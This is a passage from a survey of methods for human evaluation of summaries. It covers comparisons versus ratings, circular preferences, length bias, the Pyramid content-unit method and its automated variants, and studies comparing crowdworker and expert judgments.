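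The gain for translation is negligible, even though Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Agreement rose further, to 0.25 and 0.36, when translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in both. Marking the errors may have made the translators' decisions clearer. But choosing without marking errors cost an estimated third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

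The strongest evidence for comparisons comes from a much simpler task than judging summaries. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were. With equal numbers of annotations, the rankings from two halves of the data correlated at 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a nine-point rating scale. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. It helped most with positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. But each best-worst annotation required looking at four terms, while each rating required looking at one. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but it takes time with summaries. Steen and Markert measured working time and found ranking more efficient for coherence and rating more efficient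 for repetition.

Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons can also come from other changes in the task. Novikova and colleagues had crowdworkers judge short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. The reliability of overall quality scores (intraclass correlation) was 0.41 on a six-point scale. It rose to 0.60 when workers could use any number to score a text relative to a fixed example, and to 0.68 when they also ranked the systems' texts against each other. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came before workers compared the systems. When workers judged three aspects in a single task, the six-point scale was more reliable than ranking for informativeness (0.93 against 0.72).

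Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts, each working within one category of Chinese painting, both rate and compare the same paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments. They still needed ratings to put the paintings on a common scale from 1 to 5, because comparisons within a category can't show whether one category is better than another. Similarly, comparisons between summaries of the same article can't show whether one article's summaries are better than another's.

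The two methods can produce different results for the same texts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected people's ratings of chatbot responses and, separately, their choices between pairs of those responses. The choices disagreed with the ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. This figure overstates the conflict because many responses received the top score of 7. Two 7s counted as a tie, so any preference between them counted as a disagreement. But people also seemed to value different things with each method. They gave higher ratings to responses that contained more information, but favored accuracy when choosing between two.

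The evaluation method affected which system appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and used each to select the best of several responses. When people compared responses, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated responses, the model trained on choices improved it by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

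### What a choice leaves out

A choice does not show why the judge made it. One of OpenAI's examples is a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for wedding dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law, who is coming along, and offend her. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. Seven labelers compared two summaries of the post:

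- Summary A said that she had doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party could get things done. OpenAI's researchers considered it inaccurate, because she never explicitly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses.
- Summary B said only that she expected to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered it accurate but thought that it missed the main point of the post.

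Four labelers chose summary A and three chose summary B. Only 9 of the 21 possible pairs of labelers agreed, which is fewer than coin flips would produce on average. The labelers may all have noticed the same faults and disagreed only about which was worse. Separate ratings for accuracy and coverage could have shown whether this happened.

OpenAI told labelers to give more weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post than to its accuracy, which favors A, but also said that there were no hard rules for such trade-offs. The researchers chose this case from ten difficult ones to illustrate the problem, so most comparisons are presumably easier. Researchers can avoid the trade-off by asking about one aspect at a time, as Tang and colleagues did, but someone must still decide how much each aspect matters.

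### Circular preferences

Choices can also fail to produce any ranking. Gillick and Liu first planned to have crowdworkers compare summaries head to head, but many of the results were circular, with a single worker preferring summary *y* to *x* and *z* to *y*, but *x* to *z*. This was one reason they switched to ratings. They also wanted results they could compare with the TAC assessors' scores.

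Mistakes alone can produce such circles. Suppose that three summaries have a true order and that a judge picks the better of any two 84% of the time, with independent errors. The judge's three choices will form a circle 13% of the time (0.84 × 0.16), or 25% if the judge guesses. Occasional circles are therefore compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts them when scores are close. Gillick and Liu did not report how often circles occurred, so their workers may just have been careless or unsure.

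People can be quite consistent when choosing between options they know well. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which academics chose between publication venues. Only about 3% of choices contradicted the ranking fitted to the same person's answers. Crowdworkers reading summaries for the first time would probably be less consistent.

Even a careful judge can form circular preferences by using a different criterion for each pair. They might prefer *y* to *x* because *x* contains an error, *z* to *y* because *z* is more complete, and *x* to *z* because *x* is easier to read. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed circular preferences this way from ratings of chatbot responses, for example by comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness.

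Circles can also appear when every judge is perfectly consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three judges:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | a | b | c |
| **Judge 2** | b | c | a |
| **Judge 3** | c | a | b |

Two of the three judges prefer summary a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Fitted to these preferences, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three summaries the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, although the preferred summary in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Adding more judges with the same mix of opinions would not correct this error.

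How often a circular majority occurs depends on how judges' opinions vary. Three summaries can be ranked in six orders, and in simulations for *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of random mixes of those orders produced a circular majority. Real judges' opinions are not random mixes, so this figure is only a rough guide. Average ratings always produce a ranking or a tie, but they can hide the same conflict between judges.

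### The advantage of longer summaries

Dai and colleagues note that people who simply rank summaries often apply consistent preferences, for instance about length. OpenAI found that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and its models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. Length is then a confounder, since a model may win only because its summaries are longer.

To separate the two, OpenAI fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It is the Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for length:

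log(P / (1 − P)) = *s*A − *s*B + *β* × log(length of A / length of B)

Here P is the probability that labelers prefer A's summary, *s* is the score of each summarizer and *β* is the effect of length. When the summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the length term disappears. The difference between the scores then gives the predicted win rate.

Correcting for length reduced the win rate of OpenAI's larger model against human reference summaries from 70% to 65%, and its Bradley-Terry lead from 0.85 to 0.62. If its summaries had been 25% longer than the references, for example, the logarithm of the length ratio would be 0.22 and *β* would be about 1. Length mattered more in the comparison with a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries, where Stiennon and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap to length.

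Correcting for length may also remove some real quality. A longer summary can be better because it includes something important, and the regression cannot separate that from padding. Whether to correct depends on whether readers would want the extra words, so a study should state the intended length in advance.

Length also affects ratings. In OpenAI's ratings of news summaries, the lead baseline, which copied the first three sentences of each article, averaged 6.23 out of 7, while the human references averaged 5.54. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, and a similar correction for length reduced their score to 5.68, only slightly above the references. However, Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the chatbot responses that people preferred and those they rejected.

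### The effect of the interface

Interface design may also affect agreement, though few researchers have tested this. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, worked with six trained annotators who had judged summaries for at least six months. In the interface they already knew, the annotators picked the best of five summaries. In a new one, they could select a word to highlight every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries, and they ranked as many of the best summaries as they wished. Three annotators judged each of 500 documents in each interface.

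Average agreement on the best summary was lower in the new interface (kappa 0.46) than in the old one (0.59). It rose to 0.52 over the last 100 documents, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. The harder ranking task may explain the rest, but the task and the screen changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

All six annotators said highlighting was useful, yet one never used it and another selected 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suggest that annotators may have felt obliged to praise a tool their employer had built. The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, and the number of changes was significantly related to how well they agreed. This record could help researchers find close decisions, which the final choice alone doesn't show.

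## Counting the facts a summary conveys: the Pyramid method

People who rate or compare summaries have to decide for themselves which content matters. In the Pyramid method, researchers decide this in advance by looking at which facts several people included when they summarized the same documents. A judge then only has to decide whether a new summary conveys each of those facts.

### The procedure that Pyramid replaced

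DUC's assessors originally scored content against a single reference, one clause-sized unit at a time. By 2003, as Nenkova and Passonneau describe in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), software split the reference into units. For each unit, the assessor marked every sentence in the system's summary that expressed any part of it, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences expressed together, as 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The summary's score was the average of these estimates, so a summary with estimates of 100%, 60%, 20%, 0% and 0% for five units scored 0.36.

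Judges can struggle to say what percentage of a given meaning a sentence expresses. Nenkova and Passonneau cite a study by Lin and Hovy in which judges matched their own earlier answers only 82% of the time. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) also report in *The Pyramid Method* that the software's units ranged from a noun phrase to a complex sentence, and that NIST's assessors had trouble deciding when a unit matched.

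Relying on one reference also meant that a good summary could score badly just for choosing other facts. NIST also scored human summaries this way, and some got as little as 0.1, while some systems' summaries got 0.5. Nenkova and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2001 data which found that the choice of reference affected a score more than the choice of summarizer did.

### Finding and weighting the facts

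Pyramid starts with several reference summaries of the same documents. Annotators look for sentences with similar meanings in different references, then pick out the phrases that share a meaning. Each group of matching phrases forms a Summary Content Unit (SCU), a fact no longer than a clause. Its weight is the number of references that contain it.

Nenkova and Passonneau give an example from four references about the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland. Each has a sentence about the suspects:

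- Reference A: two Libyans indicted in 1991 for the bombing were still in Libya in 1998.
- Reference B: two Libyans were indicted in 1991 for blowing up the jet.
- Reference C: Libya harbored two Libyans whom the United States and Britain accused of the bombing.
- Reference D: two Libyan suspects were indicted in 1991.

All four sentences contain the fact that two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so this SCU has a weight of 4. A, B and D also date the indictment to 1991, which makes a second SCU with a weight of 3. The remaining content makes up nine other SCUs.

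Even this simple case takes some judgment. C has "accused" where the others have "indicted", and D's sentence doesn't mention the bombing, so the annotator has to fill it in from context. Merging phrases can also hide factual differences. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) treated Philippine Airlines' unpayable debt as one SCU, although the summaries of the airline's financial crisis put it at $2 billion, $2.1 billion and $2.2 billion.

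A fact that only one writer mentions becomes an SCU with a weight of 1. Four 100-word references produced 34 to 40 SCUs, and ten references produced about 60. The SCUs form a pyramid when sorted by weight, with the few facts that every writer mentioned at the top and the many that only one mentioned at the bottom.

### Computing the score

To score a new summary, a judge marks the SCUs it conveys, in whatever words. The Pyramid score compares their total weight with the best possible total:

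Pyramid score = D / Max

D is the total weight of the SCUs in the summary. Max is the highest total that a summary with the same number of SCUs could reach, which means taking SCUs from the top of the pyramid down. If the summary has *X* SCUs and the best possible summary would use every SCU with a weight above *j* and some with a weight of exactly *j*, then:

Max = (total weight of all SCUs above *j*) + *j* × (*X* − number of SCUs above *j*)

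Suppose four references produce 20 SCUs, and a new summary conveys six facts with weights 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last fact has weight 0 because no reference contains it.

| Weight | SCUs in the pyramid | Best six-fact summary | New summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **Total weight** | | **19** | **13** |

The score is 13/19, or 0.68. A perfect summary needs only one of the five SCUs with a weight of 2, and it doesn't matter which, so five summaries with different content could all score 1.

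Under this formula, a short summary that conveys only one fact, with a weight of 4, gets a perfect score of 4/4, or 1. Nenkova and colleagues therefore defined a modified score, in which Max depends on the average number of SCUs in a reference. In the example, the 20 SCUs appear 37 times across the four references, or about nine times per reference. The nine SCUs with the highest weights have a total weight of 25, so the new summary scores 13/25, or 0.52, and the single-fact summary scores 4/25, or 0.16. The modified score also saves judges from having to count the facts that are missing from the pyramid.

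### How stable the scores are

The 2004 evidence came from only three of DUC's document sets. Nenkova and Passonneau chose the set whose human summaries had the highest DUC scores and the two with the lowest. For each set, they added six summaries by students to the four that NIST had collected.

The method's two inventors independently identified the summary content units in the four original summaries about Philippine Airlines, and their agreement was 0.81 by Krippendorff's alpha. Their two versions produced nearly the same scores for three of the summaries, but 0.82 and 0.74 for the fourth. This is a favorable test, since the inventors are likely to share an understanding of the method.

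DUC 2005 was a harder test of agreement. Conference participants and other volunteers, who had no training and little time, matched systems' summaries to pyramids that a team at Columbia University had built. On the six document sets that two people marked, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The modified scores agreed better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.95 and an average difference of about 0.06. Two judges can find different SCUs in a summary and still arrive at a similar total. *Automated Pyramid Summarization Evaluation* (Gao, Sun and Passonneau, 2019) cites later tests in which alpha averaged 0.78 for matching summaries to pyramids and ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 for building ten pyramids.

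The choice of reference summaries can affect scores more than the choice of judge. The table shows the scores of the four original Philippine Airlines summaries. NIST used summary H as its reference, so H has no DUC score.

| Summary | DUC score | Pyramid score, three original references | Pyramid score, nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| H | – | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| I | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
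| J | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With nine references, the order is the exact reverse of the order with three. Summary A left out the airline's negotiations with Cathay Pacific, their collapse, the airline's refusal to cut jobs and the president's role in ending a strike. These facts had fairly low weights in the three-reference pyramid, but many of the six new writers included them.

Such reversals were rare overall. Nenkova and Passonneau scored the human summaries against pyramids built from one to nine references, and treated scores less than 0.06 apart as equal. Judged against the nine-reference result, pyramids built from a single reference gave the wrong conclusion for 35% of summary pairs. The error rate fell to 18% with three references, 14% with four and 10% with five. With four or more, almost all errors either missed a real difference between two summaries or found a false one, and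 the better summary almost never scored as the worse.

They concluded that stable scores need at least five references, but also called four or five a good compromise between effort and reliability. The test probably overstates the reliability of the larger pyramids, because they share most of their references with the nine-reference pyramid used as the standard.

Teufel and van Halteren studied a similar method and concluded that 20 to 30 references were necessary, rather than four or five. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the difference to Teufel and van Halteren's stricter criterion. If six systems scored between 0.64 and 0.69 and a second set of references reversed their order, Teufel and van Halteren would count this as complete disagreement, while Nenkova and colleagues would count all six systems as tied both times. Four or five references are therefore enough only for evaluations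 that don't need to detect small differences between systems.

### What the score leaves out

The most obvious drawback is the work it takes. In the DUC data from 2005 and 2006, experts identified an average of 105 SCUs per topic, and then someone had to check every system's summary against them. Nenkova and Passonneau themselves called building a pyramid laborious.

The score also does not measure readability. A summary with the right facts in a confusing order could score 1, so Nenkova and colleagues assume that someone will evaluate the language separately.

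A more serious gap is that the method does not check whether facts are true. In the worked example, the sixth fact has a weight of 0, and without it the score would rise from 13/19 to 13/17, or 0.76. That penalty is the same whether the system made the fact up or took a correct detail from the documents that no reference writer mentioned. The modified score does not penalize either case. A system can even earn credit for repeating an error in the references. For example, DUC's writers gave different figures for the size of the Exxon Valdez spill, and a system that repeated either one could match an SCU.

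Finally, importance depends entirely on what the reference writers chose to include. Counting the writers equally assumes they are equally good at the task, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge. A crucial fact that only one careful writer noticed gets a weight of 1. The method also treats SCUs as independent, although some make little sense alone. For instance, the date of the Lockerbie indictment doesn't much help a reader who doesn't know who was indicted for what.

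### Giving the work to crowdworkers

Gillick and Liu had suggested that crowdworkers might do better with Pyramid than with ratings. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues designed a version for Mechanical Turk in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019). For each reference, two workers each copied eight short factual statements, editing them where necessary to stand alone. Removing duplicates within each reference left about 51 statements per topic from four references, and the researchers drew a sample of 32.

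Shapira and colleagues skipped the difficult step of merging matching facts from different references. Repetition took the place of weights, because a fact that three writers mentioned could appear in the pool three times and so was more likely to be sampled, perhaps more than once. Five workers then judged whether each statement followed from a system's summary. The researchers discarded workers who disagreed too often with the others and took a majority vote of the rest. The score was the percentage of statements that the summary conveyed.

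They compared the resulting system scores with the experts' Pyramid scores from DUC, and did the same for the Responsiveness scores that NIST's assessors had given:

| Correlation with expert Pyramid (Pearson) | DUC 2005, 25 systems | DUC 2006, 22 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, lightweight Pyramid | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Assessors, Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The crowdworkers did at least as well as the assessors by this standard, but the comparison is biased in their favor because both Pyramid methods count facts from the same references, while Responsiveness does not use references. Even with a correlation of 0.74, many systems could change rank.

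The method's repeatability is better evidence in its favor. When Shapira and colleagues had workers judge eight systems again, the systems' scores changed by an average of 10%. In a similar test by Gillick and Liu, crowdworkers' ratings of overall responsiveness changed by 24%.

Achieving this stability cost $5.40 per summary judged, compared with about 16 cents in Gillick and Liu's study, though the summaries there were less than half as long. Cutting the number of workers per statement from five to three lowered the correlations by 0.06 to 0.08.

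### One reference and smaller facts

Newer datasets of news summaries usually have one reference per article, so facts can't be weighted by how many references contain them, and there is no full Pyramid score to compare with. The score is then the share of the reference's facts that the summary conveys. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, with 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 25 systems. They thought listing every fact in a reference was too complex for crowdworkers, so they listed the facts themselves and had workers only check whether each summary conveyed them.

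One of their references describes a Champions League football match that Bayern Munich won 6–1 against Porto. The reference yielded 13 facts, and the workers found seven of them in a system's summary, for a score of 0.54. The summary got no credit for naming the stadium, because the reference didn't name it. Judging whether a fact is present can still require interpretation. The workers decided that the summary conveyed Bayern's progress in the competition, but it said only that Bayern won the match. Teams in that round played each other twice, so a win did not guarantee progress.

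Alpha for these judgments was 0.66 after Bhandari and colleagues removed the worker on each article who disagreed most with the majority. In total, they dropped 23% of the annotations. Removing these workers raises agreement even if their judgments were correct.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, selected workers with a qualification task and got an alpha of 0.75. They wrote all the facts themselves, calling them atomic content units, and crowdworkers matched these against the summaries. The resulting benchmark, RoSE, contains about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems, on two news datasets and one of chat conversations.

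Workers from the same pool also rated summaries from 1 to 5. Alpha was only 0.27 when they rated how well a summary matched the reference, and 0.22 when they rated how well it covered the article. This is good evidence that crowdworkers agree more on small factual questions than on general ones. The drawback of the factual questions is that the workers no longer decide which facts matter, because the person who wrote the reference has already decided.

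Liu and colleagues adjusted the unit scores for length. Across 12 systems, the adjusted scores correlated at 0.76 with ratings of the summaries against the reference, but at −0.09 with ratings against the article. In a separate comparison of four systems, GPT-3, which had not been trained on this dataset's references, got the highest rating against the article but conveyed the smallest share of the reference's facts (27%). BRIO, which had been trained on those references, conveyed 43%.

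The ratings are not a reliable alternative. They correlated at 0.93 with ratings from workers who had not seen the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. The workers may therefore have been rating how much they liked the text, regardless of what the article said. Unit scores avoid much of that bias, but they depend on the quality of the reference, and the references for CNN/Daily Mail are often poor.

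### Making the facts easier to define

Nobody has defined exactly how much information belongs in one unit, and Liu and colleagues concede that a practical definition may be impossible. Annotators therefore divide the same reference differently, and larger units are harder to match. If one unit is "a British firm developed a vaccine", a summary that mentions only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop gets no credit for that unit.

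*QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaced content units with questions and answers about each verb. For "developed", the questions are what someone developed and who developed it, and the summary gets credit only for the first. Partial matches of this kind occurred for 21% of verbs. References averaged 17 question-answer pairs, compared with 11 atomic content units.

Because the rules are stricter, Zhang and colleagues were able to have crowdworkers write the questions as well as check them. The workers had to pass a qualification task of four examples, and two other workers reviewed each question. The reviewers agreed on whether a question was valid in 90.7% of cases. But both accepted the question in 89.7% of cases, and when nearly every answer is the same, much of the agreement could be due to chance. Corrected for chance, agreement is only about 0.13. The high acceptance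 rate is better evidence of the workers' ability to write valid questions than the agreement is.

Alpha among three workers was 0.74 for the main task, deciding whether a summary conveys an answer, which nearly equals the figure for atomic content units even though workers wrote the questions. The researchers still had to repair some of the data. About 10% contained duplicates, and some references had almost no questions because their sentences lacked verbs.

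Zhang and colleagues compared their scores with the atomic content unit scores for five systems on 50 articles. Kendall's tau was 0.80 at the system level, so the two methods disagreed on one of the ten pairs of systems. It was only 0.44 at the summary level, so the methods often rank summaries of the same article differently even though both count facts from the same reference. Partial credit explains some of this difference, and Zhang and colleagues' more lenient instructions on what counts as present may also contribute. A question-based score can also credit the same information more than once when several verbs share it.

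Counting facts rewards length, so both projects also calculated an adjusted score that penalizes summaries longer than the reference:

penalty factor = exp((1 − summary length / reference length) / *α*)

Here *α* is a number that researchers choose so that scores no longer correlate with length, not an agreement coefficient. Zhang and colleagues used 6, so a summary twice as long as its reference loses about 15% of its score. They also deducted for repetition, because one model sometimes repeated the same text over and over.

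### Replacing people with models

Once people have listed the facts, the list can serve for every future system, but someone must still check each new summary. Zhang and Bansal (2021), in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*, gave that job to a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In a second version, software also produced the units by splitting sentences into short phrases around their verbs. They compared both with the official Pyramid scores from TAC:

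| Correlation with expert Pyramid (Pearson) | Systems, 2008 / 2009 | Single summaries, 2008 / 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, two-word sequences | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Software units, model judge | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Human units, model judge | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.83 |

These correlations with the full method are higher than the crowdworkers' 0.74 and 0.81, but they come from different years and from more than twice as many systems. The model was also trained on human judgments of other topics in the same data. The gain over ROUGE is largest for single summaries, where errors can't average out.

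Software performs worst on dense sentences. One reference in Zhang and Bansal's data reports that the Dutch midfielder Wesley Sneijder had joined the French club Nice on a free transfer. People divided it into five facts, including his nationality and position, but the software found only two because the sentence has one main verb.

Language models do this better. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, had GPT-4 write the units and used a version of Zhang and Bansal's model to check for them. As a baseline, they simply treated each sentence of a reference as one unit. The table gives correlations with human Pyramid scores:

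| Units | Systems, TAC 2009 | Single summaries, TAC 2009 | Single summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | Single summaries, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Whole sentences | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Whole sentences worked almost as well as carefully written facts for ranking systems, so the effort of dividing sentences into facts is hard to justify for that purpose. It is worthwhile for scoring single short summaries, such as XSum's. Three of the researchers inspected samples of the units and found GPT-4's about as good as human-written ones, but the human-written units still gave better results on XSum. Part of that advantage may come from the judging model, which was trained on human-written units. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and newer models may write units that work as well as human ones.

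Later automatic methods use the newer definitions of a fact. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trained a model on RoSE's human-written units to extract units from new references. Zhang and colleagues also automated their question-based method. When a model only checked the answers to human-written questions, Kendall's tau with the human scores was 0.96 for ten systems and 0.63 for single summaries. When software also wrote the questions, tau fell to 0.73 and 0.55.

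Most of these methods don't merge matching facts and weight them, the step that gave Pyramid its name. Gao and colleagues' program, PyrEval, keeps this step by grouping similar phrases from different references. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with human Pyramid scores on 20 student summaries. On the TAC data, however, Zhang and Bansal found correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.5 for single summaries, lower than ROUGE's.

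In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) brought back weights without using human references. They had nine language models summarize the same article, used another model to extract the facts, and grouped facts with similar meanings. A fact's weight is the size of its group, and a summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the square root of its length. They used these scores to choose which summaries to train a smaller model on. The calculation resembles Pyramid's, but a fact's importance now depends on what the language models included. If those models tend to overlook the same facts or make the same mistakes, the weights will favor summaries that do the same.

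## Experiments that gave crowdworkers and experts the same summaries

Researchers first tried Mechanical Turk on language tasks much simpler than judging summaries. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) chose five tasks that experts had already labeled and paid ten crowdworkers to label each item again. They collected 21,690 labels for $25.82, and the workers' combined answers were usually about as good as an expert's. Two later experiments on summaries, by Gillick and Liu and by Fabbri and colleagues, gave much worse results.

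### Early success on simpler tasks

Four of the five tasks had answers that most people would accept as right:

- Workers scored how similar two words were, such as "boy" and "lad". The averages of ten workers correlated at 0.952 with published scores, and an earlier study with ten participants had reached 0.958.
- Workers decided whether one sentence followed from another. Their majority vote matched the experts' answer in 89.7% of cases, while experts agreed with each other in 91% to 96%.
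- Workers decided which of two events in a text happened first, and the majority vote was right 94% of the time.
- Workers decided whether "president" meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority differed from the experts on one of 177 examples, and there the experts were wrong, having labeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

The fifth task was more like rating a summary, because opinions could reasonably differ. Six experts and ten workers rated six emotions in 100 headlines on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the emotions, one expert's ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of the other experts, and one worker's at 0.42. Averaging the ratings of four workers raised the correlation to 0.59, and averaging those of ten raised it to 0.67. Fear was the only emotion for which the average of ten workers did slightly worse than one expert.

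Snow and colleagues also improved the majority vote by giving accurate workers more weight. In the simplest version of their method, a worker who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses between two answers gets 0. A fuller version, which also allowed for workers' bias toward one answer, raised accuracy by about 4 points on the sentence task and 3.4 points on the event-ordering task.

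In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) turned to translation, a harder test, and repeated an evaluation in which experts had ranked the output of 11 systems that translated German news into English. The experts were computational linguists who built such systems. For $9.75, five workers each judged the same 200 screens. Each screen showed five translations of a sentence and a professional translation for comparison.

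For any two translations, a judge could prefer either or call them equal, so random guesses would agree a third of the time. Experts agreed with each other on 58% of pairs (0.37 after correction for chance), a single worker agreed with the experts on 41% (0.12), and five workers' combined ranking agreed with them on 53% (0.30). Weighting the workers' votes raised their agreement with the experts to the level at which experts agreed with each other, even though the most active worker, who completed 190 screens, did no better than chance.

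The workers' ranking of the 11 systems had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.80 with the experts' ranking, depending on how Callison-Burch combined the votes. The correlation among experts was 0.78, but that is fairly easy to match because it compared a ranking based on a fifth of the expert judgments with one based on the rest.

These tasks involve little reading. A worker can judge a translated sentence in seconds, but must know what ten news articles said to judge the content of a TAC summary properly.

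### Eight summarizers, two rankings

Gillick and Liu had crowdworkers score summaries that NIST's expert assessors had already scored for overall and linguistic quality. They chose eight summarizers from TAC 2009 to cover the full range of the experts' scores. One was a lead baseline, which copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. For $55, two workers scored each system's summaries of 44 topics on a scale from 1 to 10.

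| System | Overall, experts | Overall, workers | Language, experts | Language, workers | Content, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 | 6.49 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 | 6.50 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| F (lead baseline) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 | 6.56 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 | 6.28 |
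| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 | 5.62 |

Both groups gave the lead baseline the highest score for language, which makes sense because a journalist wrote its sentences to follow one another. But the experts ranked it sixth of eight overall, while the workers ranked it first.

Nearly all the disagreement comes from the lead baseline. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the two columns of overall scores is 0.62 with the baseline and 0.96 without it. Once it is removed, the only difference in the rankings is that the workers scored E 0.04 points above D. The workers did not all score the same systems, so Gillick and Liu also ranked the systems after correcting for harsh and lenient judges. Those rankings give correlations of 0.55 with the baseline and 0.89 without it.

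Even 0.89 is inflated, because the systems were chosen to differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, the experts' scores showed a significant difference in overall quality for 13 of the 28 pairs of systems. The workers' scores showed one for only 8 pairs, even though two workers but only one expert rated each summary.

The same tests show a milder disagreement over the lead baseline. The experts scored A, B and C significantly higher than the baseline, but the workers found no significant difference between it and those three. The workers scored the baseline significantly higher than D, E, G and H, where the experts found no significant difference. So the two groups never reached significant but opposite results about the same pair of systems. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a researcher who wanted to know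 whether system A was better than copying the start of an article would have concluded from the experts' scores that it was, but could not have concluded this from the workers' scores.

The workers' overall scores also followed their language scores closely, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, compared with 0.31 for the experts. Gillick and Liu suspected that workers had trouble separating content from readability. The workers' scores showed 12 significant pairwise differences in language, almost as many as the experts' 15, but only 6 in content.

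### How noisy the workers' scores were

Two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random would differ by 3.3. No two experts scored the same summary, so there is no equivalent figure for them. But when a single expert scored identical summaries, the new score differed from the earlier one by only 0.54 on average.

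Gillick and Liu also calculated how much of the variation in overall scores each factor could account for on its own. Part of any such figure is accidental, because giving every judge, topic or system its own average will always fit some noise. If scores were random, the expected share would be:

(number of groups − 1) / (number of scores − 1)

The calculation used one score per summary, or 352 scores. The last column applies the formula to the workers' data.

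| Factor | Experts | Workers | Expected from random scores, workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 28% | 44% | about 25–40% |
| Topics | 40% | 13% | 12% |
| Systems | 13% | 5% | 2% |

The 44% for judges is the most quoted figure, but it is weak evidence that workers differed greatly in harshness. The workers completed only about five tasks each, so there were up to 140 of them, and that many averages would account for a large share of the variation in 352 scores even if the scores were random. With eight experts, chance would account for only 2%. Comparing 44% with 28% is therefore a poor way to tell which group was less consistent.

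The other two rows, for topics and systems, are stronger evidence against the workers' ratings. Topics accounted for much of the variation in the experts' scores, presumably because some were much harder to summarize, but for no more of the variation in the workers' scores than expected by chance. Systems accounted for slightly more of the workers' variation than expected by chance. The workers' scores therefore contained some information about which systems were better, but it took many topics to detect it.

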